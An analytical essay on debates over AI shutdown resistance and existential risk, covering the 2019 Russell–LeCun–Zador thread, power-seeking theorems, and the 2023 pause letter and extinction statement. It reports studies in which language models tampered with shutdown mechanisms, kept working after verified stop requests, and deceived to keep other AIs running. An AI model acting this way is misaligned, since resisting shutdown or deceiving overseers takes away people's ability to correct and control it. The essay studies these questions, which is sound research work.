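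Suppose the coffee is worth 1, and *p* is the chance that the human switches the robot off before the coffee arrives. The robot can expect 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it disables the human. Disabling the human is therefore better by *p* whenever *p* is above zero. With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, the expected values are 0.99 and 1, and a chance of one in a million would lead to the same choice.

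Russell's coffee robot is a counterexample to the claim that only an evolved or built-in instinct could make a machine resist shutdown. But the result depends on a robot whose only goal is coffee and a button that always works and can be pressed without penalty. Russell wrote that nobody could answer his point because it was "a simple mathematical observation". He was right about the toy example, but it cannot show how often a real machine would face such a choice.

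Russell had gone further in an earlier Vanity Fair interview, which LeCun quoted in the thread. He said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself, and that if you threaten the robot on its way to the coffee, "it's going to kill you". The first claim does not hold for a machine whose goal is to switch itself off. The second assumes that killing you is the robot's best way to protect the coffee.

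### LeCun's five replies

Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell. LeCun first correctly restated Russell's argument that a robot cannot fetch coffee if it is dead and will therefore treat staying alive as a subgoal. He then gave five replies.

His first reply was that the robot's "self-preservation instinct" disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so you can turn it off. This is right in the toy example, but the human is in danger before the coffee arrives. The reply works better as advice to give AI systems tasks that end. Olds's stock-market trader has a task that never ends, because it can always make more money.

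LeCun's second reply was that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. His third was that they would have to be "rather incompetent" to have no way to add terms to the objective when unforeseen problems appeared. He compared adding these terms to the way laws and education shape human behaviour.

The third reply assumes part of what Russell disputed, because a robot that cares only about coffee also has a reason to resist having its objective changed. The arithmetic is the same if *p* is the chance that the human will reprogram it to fetch tea. LeCun later added that people can modify a machine's firmware directly, which is true as long as the machine does not stop them.

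The last two replies concerned what would happen if the safeguards failed. LeCun argued that even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack, and that a virus can kill you without being intelligent. He also said that a second machine built only to neutralise the first would "win every time", given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. "Always" was too strong, because although chess programs still beat general-purpose language models at chess, general-purpose models have overtaken specialised systems at many language tasks.

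LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence but thought it would matter only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Unlike the article, this answers Olds and Russell's argument, though much of the answer is confidence in future engineers.

### Retaliation and brakes

Zador objected to a different part of the example and asked, "who says that's an optimal solution?" Unless the robot is all-powerful, attacking people is risky, because other people may retaliate or may already have built "protector robots" to stop it. If *r* is the chance that they stop the robot before it delivers the coffee, disabling the human is worth 1 − *r*, so the robot should do it only if *r* is smaller than *p*, the chance of being switched off. If the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent and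 the chance of successful retaliation is 20 per cent, leaving the human alone is worth 0.99 and disabling the human is worth 0.80, so the robot leaves the human alone.

Russell replied that Zador was in effect denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. The problem Russell had defined included no retaliation. Zador answered that a better comparison was finding two numbers that add up to 4. Killing people, he said, was like choosing 642 and −638, a correct solution but not a natural one. By this point Russell was defending a claim about one example, while Zador was arguing about how typical that example was.

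Zador's objection works against the Vanity Fair version of the argument, in which any threat to the coffee leads to killing. However, it is less reassuring about strong machines than weak ones, because a more capable robot can find ways to reduce *r*. Zador accepted this in the extreme case, but said that an all-powerful robot would have endless harmless alternatives, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a machine nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes he wanted to prevent. If the machine is powerful enough, people could survive but permanently lose control of their future.

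LeCun then returned to safeguards, writing that "simple terms in the objective" would easily prevent the behaviour that worried Russell. He compared the argument to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but nobody would leave out the brakes. Suppose the designers subtract a penalty, *K*, from the robot's reward if it disables a human. Disabling the human is then worth 1 − *K*, and the robot should do it only if *K* is smaller than the probability *p*. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, any penalty greater than the value of the coffee, which is 1, will protect the human.

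| What the example includes | Leave the human alone | Disable the human | Disabling is best if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell: coffee and a free button | 1 − *p* | 1 | *p* > 0 |
| Zador: a risk of retaliation | 1 − *p* | 1 − *r* | *r* < *p* |
| LeCun: a penalty in the objective | 1 − *p* | 1 − *K* | *K* < *p* |

All three conditions are correct, and they do not contradict each other. Russell showed what follows when *r* and *K* are both zero. Zador thought *r* would usually be large in the real world, and LeCun thought any competent designer would make *K* large. With both a risk of retaliation and a penalty, the robot should disable the human only if *r* + *K* is smaller than *p*.

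Safeguards are harder to build in when the task is bigger. If the robot has to deliver 1,000 cups and would deliver none if switched off, a 1 per cent chance of shutdown reduces its expected deliveries by 10 cups. A penalty of 2, which was ample for one cup, would no longer protect the human. This supports LeCun's own warning against open-ended objectives, but it also means a safeguard can fail because someone gives the same machine more to do.

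The penalty also covers only the actions that the designers thought of. If it applies to disabling humans, the robot can still lock the kitchen door or hide the off switch. LeCun's comparison with brakes does not address this problem, because carmakers know what a car has to do to stop. Richard Mallah, of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in the thread that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective. He added that companies have strong reasons to start making money from AI before it is safe enough.

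### Replies to claims that nobody had made

The clearest misreading on the sceptical side was about built-in drives. The article had argued that nobody would need to give machines a survival instinct, and Russell's example was meant to show that a machine could behave dangerously without one. Yet LeCun, in his comment about brakes, objected to "arguing that emotions of survival etc will inevitably lead to dangerous behavior", which was almost the opposite of Russell's argument.

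LeCun also wrote that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired objectives, and asked how else anyone could explain why orangutans do not try to dominate. In the coffee example, the reason to disable the human is worth only *p*, so it may be very weak. But even a weak reason is enough if the machine has no reason not to disable the human. An orangutan has reasons not to fight, because it has other needs and could be injured.

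Zador also exaggerated Russell's toy example, in which a robot disables one human. He argued against a "genocide strategy" and concluded, perhaps rightly, that killing all humans would almost never be the best plan.

Russell treated LeCun as someone who had not understood the argument. He had told Vanity Fair that people had explained it to LeCun "in very simple terms". In the thread, LeCun restated the argument accurately and said why he thought it irrelevant. Russell nevertheless wrote in his next comment that arguing against the need for built-in emotions was "completely missing the point". That was a fair criticism of the article, but neither LeCun's five replies nor Zador's comment had relied on the absence of emotions.

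LeCun and Russell also made each other sound worse. LeCun complained that Russell had called him stupid, but the passage he quoted does not contain the word. Russell called Zador's proposal for armed protector robots "frankly terrifying" and said the National Rifle Association would approve. LeCun took this remark as a possible answer to his own list and defended the list instead.

### Rossi's question and Bengio's summary

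Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed with LeCun that it would be odd to build a robot able to kill people without also giving it priorities that rule out killing them. She asked, "Why would we build machines that are not aligned to our values?" She called alignment a research challenge and did not think it was easy.

Russell replied, "That's what we are doing, all the time." He said the standard way of building AI assumes a fixed and fully known objective, and he gave the pursuit of clicks on social media as one example of the damage this does. He saw "no hope" of working out the right values in advance and putting them into a machine. He wanted machines to be uncertain about their objectives, so that they would avoid interfering with anything whose value was unclear to them. Russell answered LeCun's real claim here, because he gave reasons to think that intelligent people would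 get the objective wrong.

LeCun's proposal was closer to Russell's than the tone of the thread suggests. He wrote that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and should do so whenever bad effects appear. Both men rejected a permanently fixed objective, but LeCun relied on people to change it, while Russell wanted the machine to have a reason to let people do so.

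Bengio tried to summarise the argument. As he understood it, LeCun and Zador thought it would be stupid to give machines a drive to dominate, and Russell had answered that imperfect alignment could also cause dangerous behaviour. LeCun and Zador then said that people would add protective rules, while Russell feared that the rules would always leave a gap that a powerful AI could exploit. Bengio concluded that they disagreed about whether people could deal with misalignment. He thought it was reasonable to expect that they would, but not certain.

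Zador agreed with much of this and accepted that alignment was an unsolved problem. LeCun made two corrections, saying that societies have long used laws to set objectives for entities more powerful than any one person, such as companies, and that his defensive AI systems would be like a police force for machines rather than an army. He also suggested that if an AI became clever enough to defeat people's attempts to set its objectives, people could build equally powerful AI to set them.

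LeCun compared his proposal to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and a second judges them. Bengio, whose research group had developed the method, replied that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed while the first network trains against it, the first network ends up producing the same kind of image repeatedly. This was one of the most useful exchanges in the thread because Bengio tested LeCun's proposal against a system they both knew well.

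### Did they differ over how much risk to accept?

Bengio also suggested that LeCun and Zador might be "satisfied with a 99.9% probability" that people can solve the alignment problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. With about 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone would mean 7.7 million deaths in expectation. Two people could agree on this risk and still disagree about whether it was a reason to stop or whether the benefits of AI justified it.

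Neither LeCun nor Zador gave a probability or said what level of risk they would accept. Late in the thread, LeCun said the disagreement was about "the risk of inadvertently producing systems" that had bad objectives, could not be modified and were powerful enough to threaten everyone, and he denied that this risk was high. Russell would not have accepted the figure of 99.9 per cent either, at least for machines of the standard kind. Whatever they thought about the acceptable level of risk, they disagreed about how likely the disaster was.

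LeCun's later statements support the same reading. In *The Hub*'s interviews he said that people will not build AI if they cannot make it safe, which suggests that he would object to a large risk if he believed in one. *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (Kahn, 2023) reports that he used that word for people who think AI might threaten humanity's existence. He probably would not have chosen it if he considered the risk real but worth taking.

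Bengio's suggestion fits Russell better. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that Russell said governments were failing in their duty by letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Taken literally, with one bullet in six chambers, this means a risk of about 17 per cent, but Russell was probably not giving an estimate. He was objecting to private companies taking such a risk on everyone's behalf, and he might still object if the risk were much smaller.

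The figure of 99.9 per cent is also ambiguous. Bengio seems to have meant the chance of solving the problem once, for everyone. If it were instead the chance that each new system was safe, the chance of at least one failure among 1,000 independent systems would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. In his next comment, Bengio asked how anyone could guarantee, even if safeguards existed, that no single person would release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed, and nobody in the thread fully answered him.

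The press did little to clear this up. Two weeks later, The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) correctly identified the subject as instrumental convergence and reprinted Russell's example and LeCun's five replies. It left out Bengio's summary and ended by asking how much effort to spend on a problem that many experts thought had almost no chance of occurring. This ending changed the question and took for granted the low probability that Russell disputed.

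### Turner's review and theorems

Turner thought the participants made some good points but that the thread as a whole was badly confused. In his review, he wrote that they should have debated "the probability that seeking power is optimal", given a particular environment and their beliefs about the AI's possible objectives. He added that, depending on which danger someone has in mind, the question might instead be how likely an AI is to learn to seek power.

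The coffee robot example shows why this would have helped. Suppose we know only that *p* and *r* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Disabling the human is then best half the time. If we add a penalty *K* chosen in the same way, it is best only one time in six. If the designers always set *K* at 2, it is never best. The answer depends on assumptions about the designers and the environment, and the participants needed to argue about those assumptions.

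Turner had been working on a general version of the problem when the thread appeared. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) cite LeCun and Zador's article as an example of the view that fears about power-seeking come from treating machines like people. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and ask what an agent that always acts optimally would do under most possible reward functions. A reward function assigns a number to every state of the world, and the agent tries to maximize the total it collects.

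The argument rests on counting outcomes. Suppose an agent can end up in the library, in the garden or switched off, and must then stay there for ever. If the three outcomes are given rewards of 0, 5 and 10, there are six ways to assign them. Being off gets the 10 in two of these, and in the other four the best policy avoids shutdown. With nine places to go besides being off, the best policy would avoid shutdown in nine cases out of ten. The agent does not value survival for its own sake. The best policy usually avoids shutdown because staying on can lead to many outcomes, any of which might have the highest reward, while being off is only one.

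Turner and colleagues proved this kind of result for a large class of environments. If an agent maximises its average reward over the long run and cannot leave the shutdown state, then most ways of rearranging the rewards make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In their Pac-Man example, a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of outcomes. In the original theorems, "most" meant at least half of the arrangements. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, strengthened the guarantee, raising it to at least three-quarters in one small example.

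These theorems support Olds's claim about "almost any" goal far better than the single example of a coffee robot does. They do not answer LeCun's objection, because designers do not choose rewards by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might be hard to find one that did not encourage harmful power-seeking. Their proofs cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments, and they did not formalise when an agent that seeks power would take it from others.

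In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad developed the point about designers into an objection. Someone who meets an old lady in the street could help, insult, mug or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the moral values of these actions make helping her the wrong choice, but this gives us no reason to expect a decent person to do anything but help.

Thorstad also showed that the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into outcomes. In the library and garden example, the modeller could replace the single off state with ten harmless dead ends, in each of which the agent only counts a different kind of sheep. One of these dead ends would then get the highest reward in ten cases out of twelve. If real agents would behave this way, adding dead ends would be an easy fix for the danger. If they would see that the ten dead ends are much the same, counting outcomes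 is a poor guide to what they will do. This is a serious objection to using the theorems as a forecast, but it does not affect Russell's original point that a machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown without an instinct for survival.

Turner and Tadepalli removed some of the earlier limits. Their results also apply to agents that settle for a good enough outcome, and to others that are far from optimal. The results depend on whether changing a setting, such as the reward, would redirect the agent towards different outcomes. Turner has since criticised the framework. In a note on the 2022 paper, he wrote that the original paper mistakenly treats reward as the thing a trained AI aims for. In his later view, rewards during training strengthen some of the system's tendencies and weaken others, and the system need not end up pursuing reward.

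LeCun had made a related point in 2019, when he told Russell that existing systems learn from an objective during training and then carry out their tasks "with no regards to the objective", so they could not come up with new ways of pursuing it. This was a good correction to Russell's description of nearly all existing AI as optimising a fixed objective. It did not settle what would happen once people built systems that could plan and act on their own, which LeCun said nobody yet knew how to do.

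### Tests on real models

By 2025 such systems existed and researchers could test them. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran experiments on whether models would act to prevent their own shutdown. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025) presented these experiments as a test of the old prediction. A later paper from the same group, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), found that some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of trials, despite explicit instructions not to.

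The unfinished task seems to have caused the resistance. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examines Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's test environment. The researchers read the model's reasoning and concluded that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they told it clearly that allowing shutdown came first, it stopped resisting. This gives each side of the 2019 thread some support. The model resisted for the reason Russell had described, with no sign of a separate survival instinct, and a simple safeguard of the kind LeCun had in mind was enough to stop it.

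The safeguard does not always work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into records of programming work and gave seven models a way to check that the requests were genuine. Two models failed to comply in at most 0.3 per cent of cases in every setting, while the highest failure rate for any model was 11.7 per cent. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine but carried on, saying they wanted to finish their work. Failures were generally much more common when models had no way to check the requests. The tests cannot detect a model that prevents people from asking it to stop, and they do not show how a model would behave if it had picked up a harmful goal in training.

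The OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found models using deception to keep other AI systems from being shut down, without being told to. This does not fit the coffee example as easily, because a coffee robot would have no reason to save another robot unless that helped it fetch coffee. Models may also be imitating the human writing they learned from, a possible source of self-preservation that nobody raised in 2019.

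People still describe such results in terms of instinct. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, said of one test, "They want to survive like we do." Asked about this for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), he gave the argument about subgoals instead. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (Boudry, 2026), a sceptical essay published a month earlier, opens with the same film computer that LeCun and Zador used. Its title contradicts Hinton's first remark but does not address the argument about subgoals.

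## 2023: the pause letter, the extinction statement and the statements against them

The 2019 Facebook thread was about machines that nobody yet knew how to build. By March 2023, the public had been using ChatGPT for almost four months, and its maker, OpenAI, had just released a stronger model, GPT-4. On 22 March, Tegmark's non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories included Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk. A one-sentence statement about extinction followed in May. Both texts are short, so a reader can check each reply against the original wording.

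### What the institute asked for

The institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to ensure that any system that followed them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

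The letter explicitly did not call for a pause on AI development in general. Developers could keep making GPT-4 more reliable, training weaker systems and selling what they already had. The threshold for the pause was a weak point because the letter gave no way to measure a system's power. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute suggested measuring the computation used in a training run.

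The pause letter sets out the risks in four questions. Should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should they automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace them? Should they risk losing control of their civilisation? Only the last two concern existential risk. The words "extinction", "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear in the letter.

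The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic material, auditing, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. These requests got much less attention than the call for a pause.

Journalists often left out the threshold. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) opened by describing a demand for "an urgent pause in research", though the next paragraph was accurate. An interviewer for WNYC Studios told Bengio that the letter had called for all AI producers to stop training their systems. The Hub's interviewer introduced Tegmark as a leader of the call for a moratorium on "AI research and development". These are large scope shifts, because a halt to all training would have affected thousands of companies and universities, while the institute had in mind a handful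 of labs able to build something stronger than GPT-4.

### The citation of "Stochastic Parrots"

The letter opens with the claim that "extensive research" has shown how dangerous AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could be to society and humanity. A footnote lists twelve works in support, including Carlsmith's report, a book by Bostrom and, listed first, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

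That paper is about language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text which words tend to follow which. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that text from the web overrepresents people with power, that models trained on it repeat and amplify its prejudices, and that the datasets had become too big for anyone to document. They also warned that people read meaning into fluent text even when no one meant anything by it. They used the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together according to probability, without reference to meaning. They wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in the tests that such systems were passing.

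The paper therefore supports the claim that AI can pose serious risks to society, but not the claim that those risks come from systems with human-competitive intelligence, since much of the danger it describes comes from people wrongly believing that a machine understands them. Tegmark defended the footnote by telling Reuters that citing people "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. The citation fails by that standard, because the sentence contains the description of AI that Bender, Gebru and colleagues rejected. The letter's next paragraph contains a question about "nonhuman minds", which makes it hard to sustain the more generous reading that "human-competitive" means only that the systems score well on tests, which the paper accepts.

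Another cited researcher, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, had a similar complaint. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that existing AI could make other existential risks worse, for example by influencing decisions about climate change or nuclear war. Dori-Hacohen told Reuters that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to do that. The citation fits better here because the paper is about risks to humanity, but this paper also doesn't limit those risks to AI with "human-competitive intelligence", as the letter did. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and another of the cited researchers, stood by the letter.

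On 31 March Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had worked together on "Stochastic Parrots", published a joint statement. They agreed with some of the institute's recommendations, including watermarks, but thought that fearmongering and hype about imaginary digital minds had overshadowed these proposals. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and answer for the results, because they held the builders of a machine responsible rather than the machine itself.

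They also wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and taking of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They were right about the workers and the data, but unfair to the letter about the other two. The watermarks they had just praised are meant to counter synthetic media, and the institute had written that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". One of the four, Margaret Mitchell (not the sceptic Melanie Mitchell), told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Her stronger objection was that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant.

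Both sides misread each other. The institute cited the paper to support a view of AI that its authors had argued against, and they denied that the letter included points that it did include. The institute's error is harder to excuse, because it chose to cite the paper and could have checked the text.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's critique

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, both of Princeton, replied on 29 March in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They quoted all four questions and agreed that misinformation, the effect on labour, and safety were among the main risks of AI. But they complained that the institute had chosen a speculative version of each risk over the version that was already hurting people.

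Kapoor and Narayanan took the question about propaganda to be about malicious campaigns, and replied that writing false text is easy but spreading it is hard. They saw the real problem as carelessness, as when the news site CNET used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. But the institute had asked about "propaganda and untruth", and an article full of mistakes is a fair example of untruth, so the problem they offered as a correction was already part of the question.

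Kapoor and Narayanan similarly summarised the institute's worry about jobs as "LLMs will obsolete all jobs", referring to large language models. The letter had asked whether people should automate all jobs and had made no forecast about language models in particular. Kapoor and Narayanan expected AI to move power from workers to companies. They mentioned artists whose work had been used to train image generators without payment, and people paid less than two dollars an hour to filter toxic material for ChatGPT. The letter mentions neither of these serious harms, and a six-month pause would have done nothing about either.

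Kapoor and Narayanan's best criticism addressed a claim in the letter and the source given for it. The institute had cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 to show that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". They replied that good marks in exams designed for humans are weak evidence of how useful a system will be at work. They also called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates the power of the thing it criticises and so helps to sell it.

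They were less accurate when they wrote that the letter treats AI risk as analogous to nuclear risk or human cloning. A footnote lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics as things that society has paused, but it does not list nuclear technology. (Bengio did compare AI with nuclear weapons, but on his own blog.) They used the comparison to argue that containment would fail because language models are far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, and a model in the same class as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 MacBook Air. A model that fits on a laptop can't be contained, but the institute had not proposed containing models weaker than GPT-4, such as GPT-3. The objection works better as a prediction. If costs keep falling, a threshold that covers three companies this year will have to cover hundreds later, and the letter offers no solution beyond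 its request to track computing power.

They recognised the need to think about AI's long-term impact, although the phrase "sci-fi AI dangers" in their title suggests that they thought the existential risk unreal. They objected to the attention and resources that existential risk had taken from other problems. Techdirt reports that Narayanan called the letter's questions "nonsense", but also quotes a tweet in which he described the same long-term concerns as "valid". He objected to how people used those concerns.

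### LeCun and Ng on pausing research

In April, LeCun discussed the letter online with Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI. A LessWrong post, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, has a machine-generated, human-edited transcript. LeCun said the proposal smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". He supported regulating products but saw no point in regulating research and development, because he thought this would only reduce the knowledge people need to make AI safer.

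Later in the same conversation, LeCun said that GPT-4 was not research and that OpenAI had become a product company that kept its methods secret. If so, the training that the institute wanted to pause was mostly product development, which governments may regulate by LeCun's own principle. He and the institute still disagreed about timing. When asked what would make a pause a good idea, he said a company should try a product on a small scale and stop if it does real harm, which is how cars and aeroplanes became safe. The institute wanted proof of safety before anyone trained the system. LeCun's method is sensible for harms that start small and are reversible. It offers less protection against a system that behaves well in trials and badly once it has power, a case he did not discuss.

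Ng brought up "evil sentient killer robots", which he called speculative, but the letter doesn't mention evil, sentience or robots. He said that he would support constructive proposals, such as more safety research, transparency, auditing and public funding for basic research. The letter already included auditing and public funding for safety research, so on those points he was presenting the institute's own recommendations as alternatives.

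His practical objections were stronger. He thought that competing labs would not agree to stop, and that a government ban would be terrible innovation policy. He also rejected the comparison, made in the institute's answers to questions, with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists restricted experiments on recombinant DNA. He argued that a virus could have escaped from those laboratories and nobody could have called it back, whereas governments can order a company to shut down its servers. This is a good reply about the systems of 2023, but it assumes that people could also shut down a system that copies itself elsewhere or hides what it is doing, which is the point in dispute.

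In a newsletter the next week, *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng added that six months would make little difference on the decades-long path to human-level AI. He had suggested it might take fifty years, of which six months is 1 per cent, but six months would be 10 per cent of five years. The institute also wanted the pause for more than the delay itself, as Tegmark told The Hub that he wanted regulation to catch up. Whether six months is long enough for that depends on how fast people write rules. The newsletter's subtitle calls the letter a proposal "to pause AI research", though the text gives the threshold correctly.

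An audience member asked LeCun why his old friend Bengio had signed. LeCun put it down to politics and said that Bengio considered it intrinsically bad for companies to control a technology for profit. Bengio had given his own reasons in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He feared that people would use machines able to pass as human to manipulate politics, and that power would become concentrated in a few individuals, companies or countries. He also complained that commercial competition was eroding open science. LeCun guessed much of this, but Bengio did not call profit intrinsically bad, and LeCun did not mention Bengio's worry that someone might build autonomous systems whose behaviour departs from human goals.

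### The letter and the institute behind it

Many critics responded more to the institute behind the letter than to the letter itself. The "Stochastic Parrots" statement linked the letter to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral aims, and associated the institute with visions of space colonies and trillions of digital people, though the letter mentions none of this. The Conversation's *Let's base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future* called the phrase "powerful digital minds" a longtermist interpretation of AI, and defined longtermism as the belief that AI poses long-term or existential risks. By that definition, everyone who fears an AI catastrophe is a longtermist, including people who fear it for their own children. Bengio wrote that he did not agree with much of what longtermists had written about existential risk, and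 that harm to people alive today should not be put aside.

The critics had a reason to consider who wrote the letter. Staff at the institute, which exists to reduce large-scale risks, wrote it after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. This background helps explain why the letter includes a question about losing control of civilisation but none about wrongful arrests. It does not show that a pause is a bad idea, and it is poor evidence of what the signatories thought.

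Others suspected a commercial motive. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, observed that GPT-4 was thought to be the most powerful model, so a limit set at that level would stop OpenAI from advancing while its rivals improved. Tegmark called such suspicions "hilarious" and told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. His reply addressed the alleged motive but not the effect Spinellis described. Whatever the motive, a lab with a model weaker than GPT-4 could have kept training until it caught up. The institute addressed this effect by arguing that six months was too short for anyone to do so.

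### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried*, a university course paper, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly all the early signatories from MIT. They sent 143 emails, got 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Their contacts lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads. All the interviewees read and approved how the paper represented them.

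Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe any signatory expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. They signed anyway because they wanted AI development to slow down and thought a public warning from well-known people would help.

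They had three audiences in mind. Some hoped to reach developers, who might want to be cautious but feared losing to less cautious rivals. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter gave such companies "some cover". Others wanted regulators to act. The roboticist Alan Winfield said that regulators would make a difference, though a thousand signatures would not. Nearly everyone hoped to change the public's understanding of AI.

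A large majority did not share the apocalyptic scenario they found in parts of the letter. They talked about misinformation, phishing, fake kidnapping calls made with cloned voices, emotional attachment to chatbots, and the power of a few companies. Most mentioned lost jobs. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators, the kind of harm that Kapoor and Narayanan accused the letter of ignoring. A few held the view that critics attributed to all of them. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build powerful AI. Benjamin Rosman, a roboticist in Johannesburg, came closest to describing the difficulty with LeCun's method. He said that people normally try things, see what goes wrong and revise, but that with AI they may in future have "one shot".

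The sample is small, and people who wanted to explain or qualify their signatures had more reason than others to answer an email. Struckman and Kupiec give no count for each reason, so the evidence is no more exact than "a large majority". Even so, the answers of two dozen early signatories are enough to refute the idea that everyone who signed was preoccupied with a distant apocalypse. They equally weaken the case of anyone on the worried side who counts the signatures as votes for existential risk. Ng's objection that a pause was unworkable was right about the text, but it has less force against the people who signed it, because many of them already agreed with him.

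### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on 30 May, saying that reducing the chance that AI causes extinction should be "a global priority", like work against pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to society as a whole. Goudarzi (2023), reporting for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signatories, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. Bengio also signed.

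The centre kept the statement to one sentence on purpose. It explained in an introduction that people found it hard to speak openly about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might help. Hendrycks told the New York Times that a long list of policies would have diluted the message. The recent pause letter was longer, which had let signatories distance themselves from lines they disliked and critics pick the lines they wanted to attack. One pause letter signatory, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Statement on AI Extinction*, thought a simple statement would attract a broader coalition and keep the discussion on its subject.

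The extinction statement's brevity made it imprecise. Its one sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism, and proposes no particular law. People could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or thought it more likely than not, and whether they feared terrorists with an obedient AI or the AI itself. It mentions only extinction, which leaves out a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control. Signing it requires accepting only the weakest of the three meanings of "poses an existential threat", a risk above zero, and judging that a risk of that size deserves a great deal of attention.

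The reply that other problems matter more directly answers the extinction statement, which is about priorities, but it does not address the pause letter's claim that people risk losing control of civilisation. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) disputed the statement's claim about priorities in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the same day. They argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. That is a reason to rank the dangers differently, but it does not contradict the statement's claim that the risk exists, because people in control of a powerful AI could also cause an extinction. One does not have to belong to a camp to make this argument, since Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) names Seth Lazar among the philosophers who signed the pause letter.

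Ng wrote in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023) that he could not see how AI could lead to human extinction. This was a fair response to the extinction statement, which gives no mechanism. He quoted the Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning, who believed that a quiet majority of the field did not share the fear, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who compared it with earlier moral panics about novels, lifts and cars. The comparison proves little, because a collection of foolish alarms leaves out the ones that turned out to be justified. Ng also feared that regulators would spend their time stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons, although the statement mentions nuclear war only as a comparison. Because he respected some of the signatories, he said he would ask several of them to explain the danger and would report what he learned, which was rare in these debates.

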